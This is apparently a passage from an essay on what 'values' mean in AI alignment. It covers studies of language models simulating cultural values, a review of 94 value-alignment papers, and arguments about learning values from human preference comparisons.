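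Jiang and colleagues also trained a small model on the survey itself, which raised its score from 54.3 to 73.6 percent. This almost matches the score from copying similar people, and may be close to the most that anyone can learn from these answers. Some of the remaining errors probably concern opinions that a person's other answers don't reveal. Others must come from people answering carelessly, or in a way they wouldn't repeat a week later.

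In *Whose Values, Which Contexts, and What Signals?*, Yao, Hwang and colleagues (2026) asked more than 700 people in China, Japan, South Korea and Singapore about their own values and what they thought their community expected. The researchers then had language models answer as members of the same communities. Telling a model which culture to represent brought its answers closer to those of real people, but the answers of small random samples of real people were closer still. The simulated people also differed from one another less than real people did.

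In nearly every community, the models were closer to what people thought others expected than to what people valued themselves. We might expect this of a system that learns from text, because people write a lot about what one is supposed to do. A model might therefore be a good guide to what builders consider reasonable notice. But if it tried to describe Maya's feelings about her father, it might instead describe how daughters in her town are supposed to feel.

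### Recovering a value and constituting it

Language models show that we can recover some values from a culture's texts and other public records. Externalists make the stronger claim that culture partly *constitutes* some values, so a change in the culture could change a person's values even if their brain stayed the same.

A value can be recoverable even if culture does not constitute it. Maya's calendar, for example, can be evidence of what she values without helping to determine it. If externalists are right about Otto's hard drive, a text can also partly constitute a value that cannot be recovered from it, as was the case with Otto's value after the vandal wiped the file.

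So a model that predicted everyone's values perfectly from text wouldn't prove externalism. If a model failed to predict someone's values, that wouldn't show the values are only in the brain, since the person may not have written much. A person's reaction to being corrected by the model would be better evidence, as Ines's reaction was when her colleague corrected her.

### Ninety-four papers about values

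Many researchers who try to align AI with human values don't say what they mean by values. For *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, Smart, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) started with four influential papers about training AI systems with human feedback. They collected 576 papers from 2016 to 2024 that cited these four and matched a search for "value alignment", then sorted them by citation count. They discarded papers that mentioned value alignment only in passing, which left 94. Two team members read each remaining paper and answered a list of questions about it.

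Of the papers reviewed, 79 percent neither defined nor described values. Eighty-two percent used preferences in place of values, while 9 percent based values on principles. Ninety percent treated values as measurable, and 87 percent used some form of utility maximisation. Only 9 percent specified which group's values they referred to.

In a typical study, a model writes two replies to the same request, and a person or another model picks the better one. Researchers then train the model to produce replies that would be picked. Of the papers in which people did the picking, 77 percent didn't report how many took part.

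The sample probably exaggerates how much the field relies on preferences, because papers that cite well-known work on learning from human feedback are likely to use the same method. Smart and colleagues don't claim that their sample is complete. Readers agreed 85.5 percent of the time about whether a paper relied on preferences or principles and 75.1 percent of the time about whether it defined values, but only 51 percent of the time about whether it treated values as fixed or changing. The finding that 53 percent of papers treated values as fixed is therefore unreliable. The finding that most papers leave values undefined is more secure, because it would hold even if readers had misclassified a fair number of papers.

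### In defence of preferences

Researchers can have good reasons to study preferences without first defining values, for example when their aim is modest. Smart and colleagues quote Ouyang and colleagues, who trained GPT-3 to follow instructions and said they had aligned it with the preferences of a specific group, mostly their own labelers and researchers, and not with human values in general. They also quote Burns and colleagues, who want to align a superhuman AI researcher well enough to avoid catastrophe, and argue that this doesn't require solving the philosophy of human values first.

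Comparisons also let people use knowledge they can't put into words. Someone may see at once that one letter of condolence is kinder than another without being able to define kindness. They have learned from their culture what such a letter should be like, and their choice passes some of this on to the machine, perhaps more than a definition of kindness would. The method doesn't depend on any particular moral theory, so people who disagree about ethics can all use it.

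Asking people directly about their values also has problems. Yao and colleagues had participants fill in a standard questionnaire about their general values and then rank the values that mattered in particular situations. The questionnaire predicted which of two values a person would put first only about 53 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. For example, people on average gave more weight to conformity than to making their own choices in questions about law and rights, but did the opposite in questions about how to live. A machine may therefore learn more from people's choices in realistic situations than from a list of principles.

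But people choose between replies for many reasons. Yao and colleagues examined the reasons people gave for their choices in conversations about values or controversial subjects. Only 11.4 percent of the comments mentioned agreement with the person's values, while 55.7 percent mentioned helpfulness and 29.5 percent factual accuracy. A machine that treated every choice as a sign of someone's values could misclassify a liking for clear answers as a moral conviction. Yao and colleagues therefore recommend asking people which reply they prefer and also which values matter in the situation, and in what order.

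A preference can also leave out what an act means to the people involved, such as the respect a footballer shows by returning the ball. Defenders can reply that the options should include this meaning, so that the player chooses between returning the ball as a courtesy and rudely keeping it. They can also use the preferences people would have if better informed, as Yudkowsky does with Fred. These changes make the approach much more plausible, but the machine must then identify what the courtesy is and what information would change someone's mind.

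For Fred, that information is the location of a diamond. For Ines and her twin in another country, it includes what the lawyers around each of them count as fair. Before anyone corrects them, the two women have identical brains and would rank any options the same way. A machine that learned only from those rankings would phone the witnesses for both of them.
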